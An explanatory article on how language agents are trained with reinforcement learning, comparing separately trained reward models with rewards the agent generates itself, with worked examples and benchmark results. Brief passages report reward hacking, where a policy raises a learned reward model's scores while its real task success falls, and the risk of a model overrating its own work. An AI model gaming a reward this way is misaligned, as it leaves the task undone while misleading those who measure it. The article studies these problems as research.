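# Learned reward models and self-generated rewards for training language agents

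## How language agents are trained and where their rewards come from

A language agent is a large language model that carries out a task by acting over many turns in an environment, such as a website, a software repository or a simulated house. Developers improve these agents with reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score called a reward, and a training update makes the behaviour in the better-scoring attempts more likely. Many tasks return only a pass or a fail at the end, so researchers have looked for extra scores that reflect the steps in between. Some train a second model to supply these scores, while others take them from the agent itself, for instance from a sentence it writes about its own progress. Researchers still disagree about which source is better for training.

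Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, divides the short history of the dispute into three phases. In 2022 and 2023, developers collected human preferences between answers, fitted a reward model to them and used its scores to train the language model. From 2023 to 2025, reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 learned from automatic checks of mathematical answers, without a reward model. Since 2024, the same methods have spread to agents, whose attempts run from 10 to more than 100 turns. An automatic check at the end of such a long attempt gives little information about the steps along the way, so researchers are discussing reward models again.

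### An agent at work

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a text simulation of household chores that researchers still use to train and compare agents. In one sample game, the agent must put a clean cloth in the bathtub. It reads a description of a bathroom with six drawers, a countertop and two sinks. Its first three actions only rule out one drawer: it goes to drawer 5, opens it, finds a candle and closes it. Then it walks to the countertop, sees two cloths, takes one, cleans it at a sink, carries it to the bathtub and puts it down. The game returns the message "You won!" only after this last action, the ninth.

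At each step t, the agent receives an observation o_t, which here is a line of text about what it can see. The model reads o_t and the history of earlier observations and actions, then produces an action a_t. The action changes the environment, which returns the next observation. In this role, the language model is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible next action a probability based on the history. A trajectory, or rollout, is the full sequence of observations and actions in one attempt. Many agents also write a line of reasoning before they act, a format that *ReAct* (2022) introduced. In the paper's ALFWorld example, the agent cleans a lettuce and then writes that the dining table comes next.

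The environment reward is the score that the task itself returns. For the cloth task it is 1 on success and 0 otherwise, and a run that reaches 50 steps counts as a failure. The numbers vary across training code. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026), for example, gives 10 for success and deducts 0.1 for an invalid action. Other tasks give partial credit. *WebShop* (2022), a simulated online shop, returns a value between 0 and 1 based on how well the purchase matches the requested attributes, options and price, but the agent receives it only once, after it has bought something.

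### The problem of crediting single steps

The successful cloth run earns a single reward of 1 for all nine actions, so the reward doesn't distinguish taking the cloth from opening the drawer. The reward for a failed run is just as uninformative. An agent that cleans the cloth but runs out of steps on its way to the bathtub earns 0, and so does an agent that opens and closes drawer 5 until time runs out.

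Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it gets worse as tasks get longer. Zhang cites one software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). If such a run fails because of one wrong call at turn 3, the dozens of correct actions after it get the same penalty as the mistake.

Some remedies keep the task's reward and change only how it is divided among the agent's actions. *VICT* (2026) lists several. One compares actions that different attempts took from the same state of the environment, and another asks a language model in hindsight how useful each action was. *Self-Credit* (2026) is harder to classify because the agent helps decide where the credit goes. While summarising its run, the agent cites the turns it considers critical. Training compares the cited actions across successful and failed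 attempts, then strengthens the credit for those turns. The outcome of the task still determines whether there is any credit to assign.

### Group relative policy optimization

Most of the experiments in this dispute turn rewards into training updates with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, about the size of the policy, to predict the reward. GRPO drops that network and instead compares each attempt's reward with the average over several attempts at the same task. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) uses a typical setup of eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, or 128 trajectories per update.

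The advantage of attempt i measures how much better it did than its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose one of eight attempts at the cloth task succeeds. The mean reward is 1/8 = 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. The success gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331 ≈ 2.65, and each failure gets −0.125 / 0.331 ≈ −0.38. For pass/fail rewards, the formula reduces to √(failures/successes) for a success and −√(successes/failures) for a failure (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026, *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*).

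| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none present |

The update then raises the probability of every token the model wrote in trajectories with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move the policy. In plain GRPO the whole trajectory shares one advantage, so if the sample run above is the only success, opening drawer 5 gets 2.65, the same as picking up the cloth. Wang, Basu and colleagues point out that a guessed answer also receives the same weight as a reasoned one, and that this weight is largest when successes are rare.

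When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses one of the versions of GRPO that skip the division by the standard deviation. In this version, a lone success would get an advantage of 0.875 and each failure −0.125, but a group of failures still yields zeros. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) documents a group of eight failures on a problem that allowed the model to run code. Four attempts used up their whole text budget without running any code, a fifth was cut off after one failed call, and three used all their turns and settled on a faulty algorithm. A reader could tell the attempts apart from their records, but GRPO gives all eight the same advantage of zero.

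Such groups are common. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, report the problem in 28 to 45 percent of training batches on mathematics tasks. Their remedy, which adds invented reward values to the group's statistics, raised accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points. In a group of failures, however, it assigns all eight attempts the same negative advantage, so it still cannot favour a near miss over a hopeless attempt, which would require a score that differs between failures.

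*CoRPO* (2025) shows that when the reward includes an added score, such as partial credit or a judge's marks, GRPO can reinforce a failed attempt merely because it was less bad than the group average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse. If the added score gives one of eight failures 0.1 and the others nothing, the mean is 0.0125, the standard deviation is about 0.033, and the favoured failure gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a real success among seven failures. In a group of failures, the added score alone determines what the policy learns, however small it is, so its accuracy matters a great deal.

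### Reward models and internal rewards

A reward model is a function with learned parameters that takes a task and an attempt at it and returns a number. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish it from a rule-based checker, such as the ALFWorld success test, which has no learned parameters. An external reward model is separate from the policy and is trained on labels, preferences or outcomes. Developers train it as a classifier when they have pass/fail labels. For preferences, they minimise −log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected)), where R is the model's score and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This loss shrinks as the preferred attempt's score rises relative to the rejected one's. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so their absolute values have no fixed meaning.

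An outcome reward model would return one score for the whole cloth run. A process reward model scores each step, given the task and the steps before it, so it would return nine scores for the nine actions. The meaning of a step's score depends on the training labels, some of which record whether the step was correct in itself and others how likely the task is to succeed from that point on. Opening drawer 5 could be judged a sensible step without changing the chance of success. *DeepSeekMath* also describes how GRPO can use step scores, with each token's advantage equal to the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. A good step therefore adds credit to itself and the steps before it, but not to later ones.

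An internal reward is a training score that the agent produces from its own text, its probabilities or the agreement between its samples. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such method, Self-Guide, in which the agent writes a short assessment of its progress before each action and training converts the assessment into a score. Other methods reward the answers that a model assigns the highest probability or gives most often.

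In reward-policy decoupling, the reward source and the policy have separate parameters and improve through separate updates. Conventional reward models are decoupled in this way, but in Self-Guide a single update changes both the agent's actions and its assessments.

### Four questions about any reward

The terms "external" and "internal" each cover several properties that don't always occur together. For any reward, it helps to ask which model's parameters produce the score, what data shaped those parameters, whether the score changes as the policy changes, and whether anything outside the model checks it.

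A reward model can have its own parameters and still originate from the policy. In *DCRL* (2026), the reward model starts as an exact copy of the policy, and each then receives its own updates. Such a copy may start with the policy's blind spots, whereas a model fitted to human labels has at least been trained on some outside evidence.

A separate reward model can also be updated during training. *DeepSeekMath* notes that an old reward model may no longer suffice once the policy has changed, and its iterative version retrains the reward model on fresh samples from the policy, mixed with 10 percent older data. *Cooper* (2025) updates a separate reward model alongside the policy to address a related problem, reward hacking, in which a policy trained long enough against a fixed scorer tends to find ways to raise its score without doing the task better.

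*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), classifies rewards by the evidence behind each score, which can be human criteria, statistics of the model itself, stored reference answers, or observable results in an environment. This classification comes closest to the question about outside checks. Models that learn to judge their own outputs fall between its categories, because many of them still start from human-written examples or instructions.

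| Reward | Whose parameters | Data behind the score | Changes with the policy | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld success test | None, a fixed rule | None | No | The rule itself |
| Fixed preference-based reward model | A separate model's | Human comparisons | No | Only through the original labels |
| *Cooper* | A separate model's | Automatically labelled answers | Yes, through its own updates | Rules and reference answers |
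| Self-Guide | The policy's | No separate data set | Yes, through the same update | Task outcome counts towards the total, but nothing checks each assessment |
| Majority vote among samples | The policy's | No separate data set | Yes, through the same update | None |

### Two meanings of "external"

Papers on this subject use "external" in incompatible ways. In the Self-Guide paper, Wang and colleagues use "external reward model" to mean a separately trained scorer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies training without correct answers to learn from, and it calls a reward external if it is based on something other than the model's own confidence or the agreement among its answers. This definition includes rewards from program execution, proof checkers and self-verification. The paper tests self-verification on an arithmetic puzzle called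 Countdown, where the model proposes an expression and then judges, under a second prompt, whether it reaches the target number. It classes this as external because checking an expression is much easier than finding one.

However, the policy's own parameters produce that verdict, so self-verification is internal under the definition given above. Good results for self-verification therefore do not support separately trained reward models, even though the paper classifies self-verification as "external". The paper's warnings about "intrinsic" rewards concern confidence and voting. He and colleagues do not analyze general self-rewarding methods, so a written assessment such as Self-Guide's needs its own evidence.

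### The two positions

Supporters of external reward models value their independence from the policy. Labels and outcomes provide information that the policy lacks, and the policy cannot raise its score just by rating its own work more highly. A separate model can also score every step, and developers can test it against known answers before using it to train any policy.

Supporters of internal rewards reply that an agent can read its own assessment before it acts, and that its judgement can improve along with its behaviour, on the situations it now meets. Wang and colleagues argue that separate evaluators add overhead and "can drift away from the policy's evolving rollout distribution" (the kinds of attempt the policy currently makes).

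Researchers disagree about which signal better steers an agent while it acts, what happens when the reward and policy are updated separately or together, and how much a model can learn from its own judgement before it starts scoring its own work too highly.

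## The case for a reward model trained on separate data

Supporters of a separate reward model see judging as a skill that developers can teach and test separately from acting. They value the model because it is independent of the policy and can be reused. Once trained on task outcomes or human labels, it can score attempts by several policies.

In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue that fine-tuning a reward model should carry over to unfamiliar tasks better than fine-tuning a policy. Fine-tuning a policy changes the probabilities of the tokens it writes, which may make valid sequences of actions less likely if the training tasks never required them. A reward model only has to predict how well an attempt is going, so they expected it to depend less on particular wording. In a first experiment, they fine-tuned a policy on one task at a time, and it got worse at the others. When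 they fine-tuned a reward model on one task and used it to pick the best of five attempts, results mostly improved on the other tasks too.

### From preferences to step scores

Reward models are traditionally trained on human comparisons. The preference loss introduced earlier is about 0.13 when the preferred attempt scores 2 points higher than the other and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower, so wrong rankings cause much larger corrections than right ones. The same loss works for single steps if the two candidates are actions from the same state. However, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, note that annotators apply different standards, that good comparisons are expensive, and that the resulting models often judge unfamiliar material poorly.

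Agent tasks are another source of labels. Because the environment shows whether the agent succeeded, developers can estimate the value of a step from what happened after it. Two papers from 2025 do this with different methods, both called AgentPRM (PRM is short for process reward model).

### Choudhury's AgentPRM

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, alternates between training a reward model and training a policy. The current policy first attempts many tasks, several times each, and receives the usual reward at the end of every attempt. The method then groups the attempts that took the same action a in the same state s, where the state includes everything the agent has observed and done so far. The training target for that action is the average of what these attempts went on to earn:

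Q̂(s, a) = (1/N) Σ γ^(T_i − t) r_i

Here N is the number of attempts in the group, r_i is the final reward of attempt i, and T_i − t is the number of steps that attempt took after step t. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and values below 1 favour quicker successes. Researchers call this a Monte Carlo estimate because it averages over sampled attempts. If γ is 1 and the task returns only a pass or a fail, the target is the share of attempts that succeeded.

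Suppose eight attempts at a three-step version of the cloth task all begin by taking the cloth. Five then clean it. Four of those put it in the bathtub and succeed, while the fifth runs out of steps. The other three put the dirty cloth in the bathtub and fail.

| Action | Attempts that contain it | Successes among them | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the cloth | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Clean it | 5 | 4 | 0.8 |
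| Put the clean cloth in the bathtub | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Put the dirty cloth in the bathtub | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Plain GRPO would give every action in a successful attempt the same credit. The Monte Carlo target is higher for cleaning than for taking the cloth, because attempts that include cleaning succeed more often. In practice, many actions occur in only one attempt, so their target is just that attempt's result.

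Next, a language model learns to predict the targets. Its loss for a prediction Q is

−[Q̂ log Q + (1 − Q̂) log(1 − Q)]

which is lowest when Q equals Q̂. The fitted model can then score actions that never appeared in the data. In the final stage, the policy learns to choose high-scoring actions without moving too far from its previous version. It maximises

E[Q(s, a)] − β · KL(new policy ‖ previous policy)

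where E is the average over states and actions, KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and β sets the weight of this penalty. The reward model has learned only from the previous policy's attempts and may misjudge very different ones, which is why Choudhury includes the penalty. The new policy then produces fresh attempts and the cycle starts again. The reward model therefore does change over time, but through its own update on new outcomes.

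Choudhury used Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion parameters as both policy and reward model. Over three rounds of training on ALFWorld, with a limit of 30 steps per game, success on unfamiliar games rose from 64.9 to 88.1 percent. With the same prompt but no training on the game, GPT-4o solved 65.7 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 76.1 percent. The baselines did not include the same Llama model trained directly on the pass/fail reward. The experiment therefore shows that step scores can train a capable agent, but not that they work better than the pass/fail reward.

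The choice of training states also affected the results. In the first round, the policy normally reached 73.9 percent. With the same reward model, it reached 82 percent when half of the states came from an expert's attempts, and 84 percent when it was given an extra instruction to explore possible strategies. Choudhury also tried the preference loss on pairs of actions from the same state and got similar results. These pairs could come only from states visited in several attempts, so this version had much less data.

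With longer training against a reward model fitted to 10,000 attempts, the policy's success rate peaked at 82 percent, began to fall after 400 training steps, and eventually reached 70 percent. The reward model's scores on validation data kept rising over the same period. Choudhury calls this reward hacking. To detect it without measuring success, he trained several reward models on different parts of the data, but all their scores rose as well. The policy could not change the reward model, because the two had separate parameters, but it could still exploit the reward model's errors.

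### Learning from demonstrations

Some tasks have no automatic success test. Choudhury's InversePRM replaces that test with expert demonstrations, which can come from people, hand-written rules or another model. A step score Q estimates everything still to come, so subtracting the next step's score leaves the contribution of the step itself:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, and a′ is an action the current policy would take there. The reward model is trained as a classifier on this difference. Training raises the difference for steps from the demonstrations and lowers it for steps from the policy's own attempts, including those from earlier rounds. The policy then learns from Q as in AgentPRM.

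In the experiment, the expert was an 8B Llama model that had learned from GPT-4o's feedback. Choudhury sampled 10,000 of its demonstrations and compared InversePRM with a policy that simply imitated them.

| Agent on unfamiliar ALFWorld games | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Expert | 91.0 |
| Imitation of the expert | 63.4 |
| Shared starting policy | 64.9 |
| AgentPRM after one, two and three rounds | 73.9, 85.8, 88.1 |
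| InversePRM after one and two rounds | 82.8, 86.6 |

Choudhury's explanation is that an imitator struggles to recover once it leaves the expert's path, whereas InversePRM also learns from the policy's own mistakes. The demonstrations evidently help in the first round, when a policy that learns only from outcomes must find successful actions by trial and error. It is less clear how much data they save, because Choudhury reports 10,000 attempts per round for AgentPRM in one place and 70,000 attempts in another, with the same success rates.

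### Promise and progress

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, argue that a step score should reflect how a step relates to the one before it. They give the example of an agent that must log in before it can post a comment. Opening the login page takes the agent away from the page it wants, yet the task requires it. They therefore train the reward model on two quantities. Promise, Q(s_t, a_t), is the expected final reward after action a_t in state s_t. Progress is the amount by which the action improves on V(s_t), the average promise of the actions the policy might take there:

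A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t)

If actions have fixed effects and the only reward comes at the end, V(s_t) equals the promise of the previous action. Progress is then the change in promise from one step to the next:

A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) − Q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

In the cloth example, cleaning it has a promise of 0.8 and a progress of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Putting the dirty cloth in the bathtub has a promise of 0 and a progress of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

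With M_t for the model's prediction at step t and Q̂_t for the target, the loss is

½(M_t − Q̂_t)² + β[(M_t − M_{t−1}) − (Q̂_t − Q̂_{t−1})]²

Xi and colleagues set β, the weight of the progress term, to 1. Suppose two successive targets are 0.5 and 0.8, and the model predicts 0.6 and 0.7. Each prediction is off by only 0.1, but the predicted change is 0.1 instead of 0.3, and the progress term penalises this larger error of 0.2.

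Xi and colleagues obtain the targets through temporal-difference learning, which uses the model's later predictions to correct its earlier ones. The residual δ_t measures how much the estimate changed at step t, and the target adds up later residuals with shrinking weights:

δ_t = r_t + γM_t − M_{t−1}

Q̂_t = M_{t−1} + δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

They set λ, which controls how quickly the weights shrink, to 0.95. The target for the last step is the actual outcome.

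Suppose the model predicts 0.4 for taking the cloth and 0.5 for cleaning it, and the attempt then succeeds at the third step. Let γ be 1, and let the outcome replace the model's prediction at the last step, since adding both would count the success twice. The residuals are 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 for the second step and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the third. The targets are then:

- **Take the cloth:** 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.95² × 0.5 ≈ 0.95
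- **Clean it:** 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.98
- **Put it in the bathtub:** 1

Taking the cloth gets a target of about 0.03 in a three-step attempt that skips the cleaning and fails, if the model predicts 0.4 and 0.2 for the first two steps. If the two kinds of attempt are equally common, the average target is 0.49, close to the 0.5 obtained by counting successes. In longer attempts, the outcome has less influence on the targets for early steps. Twenty steps before the end, its weight is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, and the rest of the weight is on the model's own predictions. Using these predictions reduces the sampling needed but can carry the model's errors into its targets.

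Xi and colleagues tested the reward model on *WebShop*; on BabyAI, where an agent follows instructions in a grid world; and on TextCraft, where it crafts items from Minecraft recipes. The results below are for a 3B Qwen2.5 policy. The reward models guided a search over the policy's actions, while the fine-tuned policies made a single attempt.

| Method | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
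| Fine-tuning on expert attempts | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the policy's own successes | 48.0 | 64.5 | 36.0 |
| Outcome reward model | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Step-value model without the progress term | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The gains on WebShop and TextCraft are large, but the 0.7-point lead on BabyAI means little with 90 test tasks. AgentPRM also did better than a Monte Carlo version that used 1.5 to 2.8 times as many sampled tokens. But that version gave a step the label 1 if any of 16 continuations succeeded, so a step with a slim chance of success could get the same label as one certain to succeed. Choudhury's averages distinguish such steps, but Xi and colleagues did not test them.

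They also used the reward model to train the 3B policy on BabyAI and TextCraft with proximal policy optimization. The policy improved faster or more steadily than it did with the other reward models. However, the only reward for each attempt was the score of its final step. The reward model had learned from every step but served as an outcome reward model, so the experiment provides little evidence about rewarding each step during training.

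### Testing the judge and reusing it

Developers can test a separate reward model on attempts whose quality they already know. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) provides human labels for how effective each step was in attempts by tool-using agents. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) uses task outcomes as labels to test Precog-RM, a small network that compares an attempt with a few labelled attempts at the same task. The test measures the probability that Precog-RM ranks a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing.

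On new tasks, Precog-RM scored about 0.86 for policies whose attempts were in its training data. For other policies, it averaged 0.795 when trained on one policy's attempts and 0.835 when trained on two. A reward model can therefore judge attempts by policies it wasn't trained on, with some loss of accuracy, and more varied training data reduces that loss.

Xia and colleagues tested reuse more directly. They trained an 8B reward model on one Llama policy's attempts at three kinds of task, then used it to pick the best of five attempts on nine kinds, six of them new. The average score rose from 52.7 for a single attempt to 61.5. Extra attempts alone don't explain the gain, because the same 8B model without reward training reached only 52.1 when prompted to choose among five attempts.

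The reward model also raised the average scores of five other policies, by between 2.9 and 12.6 points, with the largest gain for a 70B Llama model. Scores on some tasks fell, however. With a 14B Qwen policy, for example, the score on one set of tool-use tasks dropped from 80.0 to 48.3. A developer would need to test each combination of policy and task before relying on the reward model. Xia and colleagues left reinforcement learning for later work, so their results concern choosing among finished attempts.

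### General-purpose reward models

Dou and colleagues try to avoid building a new judge for every domain. They pre-train a reward model, POLAR, to tell language models apart, which requires no human labels. It learns to score a pair of answers from the same model above a pair from different models. If A₁ and A₂ come from one model and B from another, the loss is

−log σ(R(A₁, A₂) − R(A₁, B))

POLAR then learns from a smaller set of human rankings which differences matter to people. During policy training, it compares each answer with a reference answer and gives a higher reward the more consistent the two are. Developers must therefore supply a reference answer, written by a person or a strong model, for every training prompt.

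Dou and colleagues trained four policies with POLAR and tested them on 20 benchmarks. The 7B version raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B from 47.4 to 56.3, while a conventional reward model ten times as large raised it to 49.6. The reference answers alone don't account for such gains, since another policy, InternLM3 8B, went from 56.5 to 56.4 when fine-tuned directly on the references but reached 63.2 with POLAR. The benchmarks cover areas such as instruction following, coding and mathematics, but don't show how well POLAR would judge long attempts by agents.

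The same experiments show a limit of testing a judge before training a policy with it. The 1.8B and 7B versions of POLAR predicted human preferences about equally well, yet the Llama policy averaged 52.7 after training with the smaller one and 56.3 with the larger. Versions without the pre-training also did well on preference tests but produced weaker policies. Training with one conventional reward model slightly raised the Llama policy's average but lowered its coding score from 70.7 to 59.2. A test on fixed examples can rule out a poor judge with little compute, but developers still have to train a policy with the judge to find out whether it works.

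### What a separate reward model costs

Human step labels are expensive because every step needs its own. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites two benchmarks that average 7.1 and 13.4 steps. Resampling replaces human labeling with computation. Xi and colleagues used 16 continuations per step for their Monte Carlo comparison. At that rate, the nine-action cloth run would need 128 continuations, 16 for each of the first eight actions and none for the last, since nothing follows it.

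The resulting labels are also noisy. *SCAN* (2025) explains that the model completing the attempts makes mistakes, so it can fail even after a correct step. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) calls this kind of labelling unreliable, and infeasible for complex, long tasks. Too little data can also destabilise training. In one of Choudhury's runs with 10,000 attempts, noise in the reward model caused the policy's success rate to fall from 64 to 32 percent before recovering. Training became stable when he mixed in progress estimates from an older policy, but those estimates required 70,000 more attempts.

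Supporters reply that developers can collect labels with fewer attempts. Both AgentPRM methods label every step using complete attempts, without restarting from the middle. Zheng and colleagues describe a system in which people provide labels only where automatic ones are uncertain. Reward models can also be trained on little data. Xia and colleagues' model averaged 57.6 with about 4,000 labelled states, compared with 52.1 for the untrained judge.

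Once an agent has sent an email or paid for an order, it cannot go back and try something else. For software tasks, *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) uses sandboxes that can save and restore their state, so the agent can try a different action from the same point. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) restores states from saved copies or by replaying earlier actions. Replay works only if actions always have the same effects and any outside systems can be reset, and the paper leaves irreversible side effects to future work. The AgentPRM methods don't need to restore intermediate states, but they still need an environment where the agent can fail repeatedly without doing much harm.

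Another option is to judge actions without carrying them out. In *PRO-CUA* (2026), an agent that operates a computer proposes several actions for a recorded screen, and a process reward model grades them. This avoids repeated use of live websites, but the effects of the actions are not observed. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) suggests a similar approach for conversations with real users, in which a language model labels partial conversations directly. This requires fewer conversations but produces noisier labels. In both cases, the training signal depends more on a model's evaluations and less on observed outcomes, which weakens one of the main arguments for a separate reward model.

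A separate judge also takes memory and computing time. Choudhury's reward model was as large as the policy. But judges can be much smaller, and can even reduce the total computation. Precog-RM has only two transformer layers, which process the output of an existing text-embedding model. Gill and colleagues used it during GRPO training of an 8B Qwen model on customer-service tasks. When Precog-RM predicted an attempt's outcome with high confidence, they stopped the attempt and used the prediction as its reward.

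| Training | Computation saved | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | none | 35.0% |
| Cautious early stopping | 10.1% | 35.6% |
| More frequent early stopping | 47.3% | 31.9% |
| Most frequent early stopping | 63.0% | 28.3% |

The small saving caused no measurable loss. Larger savings replaced more real outcomes with predictions, and the policy learned less. The policy had solved 20.8 percent of the test tasks before training, so the most frequent stopping reduced the improvement by almost half.

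Reward models transfer less easily to new kinds of task than to new policies. Zheng and colleagues judge that process reward models transfer to new tasks less well than outcome reward models, because a step in a mathematical derivation differs from a step in running a program. Precog-RM did no better on unfamiliar benchmarks than the same network without training, no matter how much data from other benchmarks it was trained on. The reward model of Xia and colleagues transferred better, perhaps because it started as an 8B language model with broad knowledge. Even so, using it to choose among the original 8B policy's attempts lowered the average score on one unfamiliar set of planning games from 37.7 to 33.3.

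## The case for a reward the agent generates itself

A reward that the agent generates itself avoids most of the drawbacks of a separate reward model. In Self-Guide, Wang and colleagues use one short assessment by the agent to guide its next action and later to help score the attempt.

### How Self-Guide works

Before each action, the model receives a prompt with the task, the first observation and the attempt so far. It must reply in exactly two lines, one giving a brief reason and the other labeling the latest step as positive, neutral or negative. A positive step clearly brings the task closer to completion or gathers information the agent will need. A negative step wastes time, undoes progress or leaves the agent stuck. The same model then receives a second prompt with the label and the reason, and chooses its next action.

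In the cloth task, an agent that has just cleaned the cloth might write that the cloth is ready for the bathtub and label the step positive. It might label a step neutral if it opens drawer 5 and finds a candle, and negative if it opens the same drawer again.

If h_{t−1} is the history of earlier observations, assessments and actions, the policy π first samples an assessment z_t and then an action a_t:

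z_t ~ π(· | h_{t−1}, o_t)

a_t ~ π(· | h_{t−1}, o_t, z_t)

During training, each label also becomes a number r_t, which is +0.1 for positive, 0 for neutral and −0.1 for negative. The total reward for an attempt τ at training stage u is

R(τ; u) = R_env(τ) + λ(u) Σ r_t

where R_env is the environment reward and λ(u) is a weight between 0 and 1. GRPO compares these totals within a group. If all eight attempts at the cloth task fail, the labels can therefore favour one that at least cleaned the cloth.

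Wang and colleagues describe this as step-level credit, but the formula adds up the labels before GRPO compares the attempts. A wasted step that the agent labelled negative still becomes more likely if the attempt as a whole did well. Unlike the DeepSeekMath method for step scores, this formula doesn't assign credit to particular actions within an attempt.

Each update trains the assessments along with the actions, which is what Wang and colleagues mean by the "co-evolution" of policy and internal reward.

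### The trust schedule

An untrained agent may judge its own steps badly, so rewarding it based on its early labels could reinforce its mistakes. Wang and colleagues therefore change the weight λ over 100 training steps, each one round of attempts and updates.

| Training steps | Weight of the labels | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–40 | 0 | The agent uses its assessments to choose actions but learns only from the environment reward |
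| 40–50 | Rises from 0 to 1 | The labels begin to count towards the reward |
| 50–70 | 1 | The labels count in full |
| 70–80 | Falls back to 0 | The labels lose their influence |
| 80–100 | 0 | Only the environment reward counts |

They call this a trust schedule and describe its principle as "trust follows competence", but the weight follows a timetable fixed in advance. The training procedure doesn't check whether the labels have become accurate before it starts rewarding the agent for them.

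### Results on three benchmarks

Wang and colleagues tested Self-Guide on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of simple science experiments. They used three Qwen models with 1.7, 4 and 7 billion parameters. Attempts could last up to 50 steps on ALFWorld, 30 on ScienceWorld and 15 on WebShop.

They first added the assessments to ReAct without any training. The table gives success rates in percent.

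| Model | Prompting method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | ReAct | 10.2 | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| | ReAct with guidance | 21.1 | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | ReAct | 20.3 | 9.9 | 11.3 |
| | ReAct with guidance | 58.6 | 10.4 | 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ReAct | 42.2 | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| | ReAct with guidance | 55.5 | 10.0 | 13.3 |

The 4B model solved almost three times as many household tasks with guidance as without it. On the other two benchmarks, the gains ranged from 0.5 to 6.9 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model gives itself useful guidance only in settings it already understands fairly well. Reflexion, in which an agent writes a critique of its attempt and uses it to retry the task, scored higher than the guided agent on ScienceWorld and WebShop with all three models. The 7B model reached 29.0 percent on WebShop with Reflexion and 13.3 percent with guidance.

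This is why Self-Guide trains the guidance together with the policy. The experiments compared ordinary GRPO with two versions of Self-Guide. In one, the agent wrote assessments but received only the environment reward. In the other, the labels also counted as reward, following the trust schedule.

| Model | Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | GRPO | 72.7 | 42.6 | 32.0 |
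| | With guidance | 81.3 | 49.3 | 49.2 |
| | With guidance and reward | 89.8 | 52.1 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 86.7 | 59.3 | 71.9 |
| | With guidance | 91.4 | 62.6 | 77.3 |
| | With guidance and reward | 96.9 | 65.0 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 83.6 | 64.0 | 65.6 |
| | With guidance | 92.2 | 72.5 | 76.6 |
| | With guidance and reward | 95.3 | 75.4 | 80.5 |

Self-Guide improved the success rate in all nine comparisons, by 12.3 points on average. About two thirds of that gain, 8.2 points, came from guidance, where the agent writes an assessment before acting but still learns only from the task's own reward. The internal reward added the other 4.1 points. Its contribution was as high as 8.5 points for the 1.7B model on ALFWorld but only 0.8 for the 4B model on WebShop, a difference that is hard to interpret without repeated runs. The comparison doesn't include a trained external reward model,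 so it measures the value of adding an internal reward to GRPO but doesn't show which kind of reward works better.

The training curves for the 1.7B model fit this division. The agent did better with guidance than under plain GRPO from the first steps. Adding the internal reward began to improve on guidance alone around step 40, when the labels started to count.

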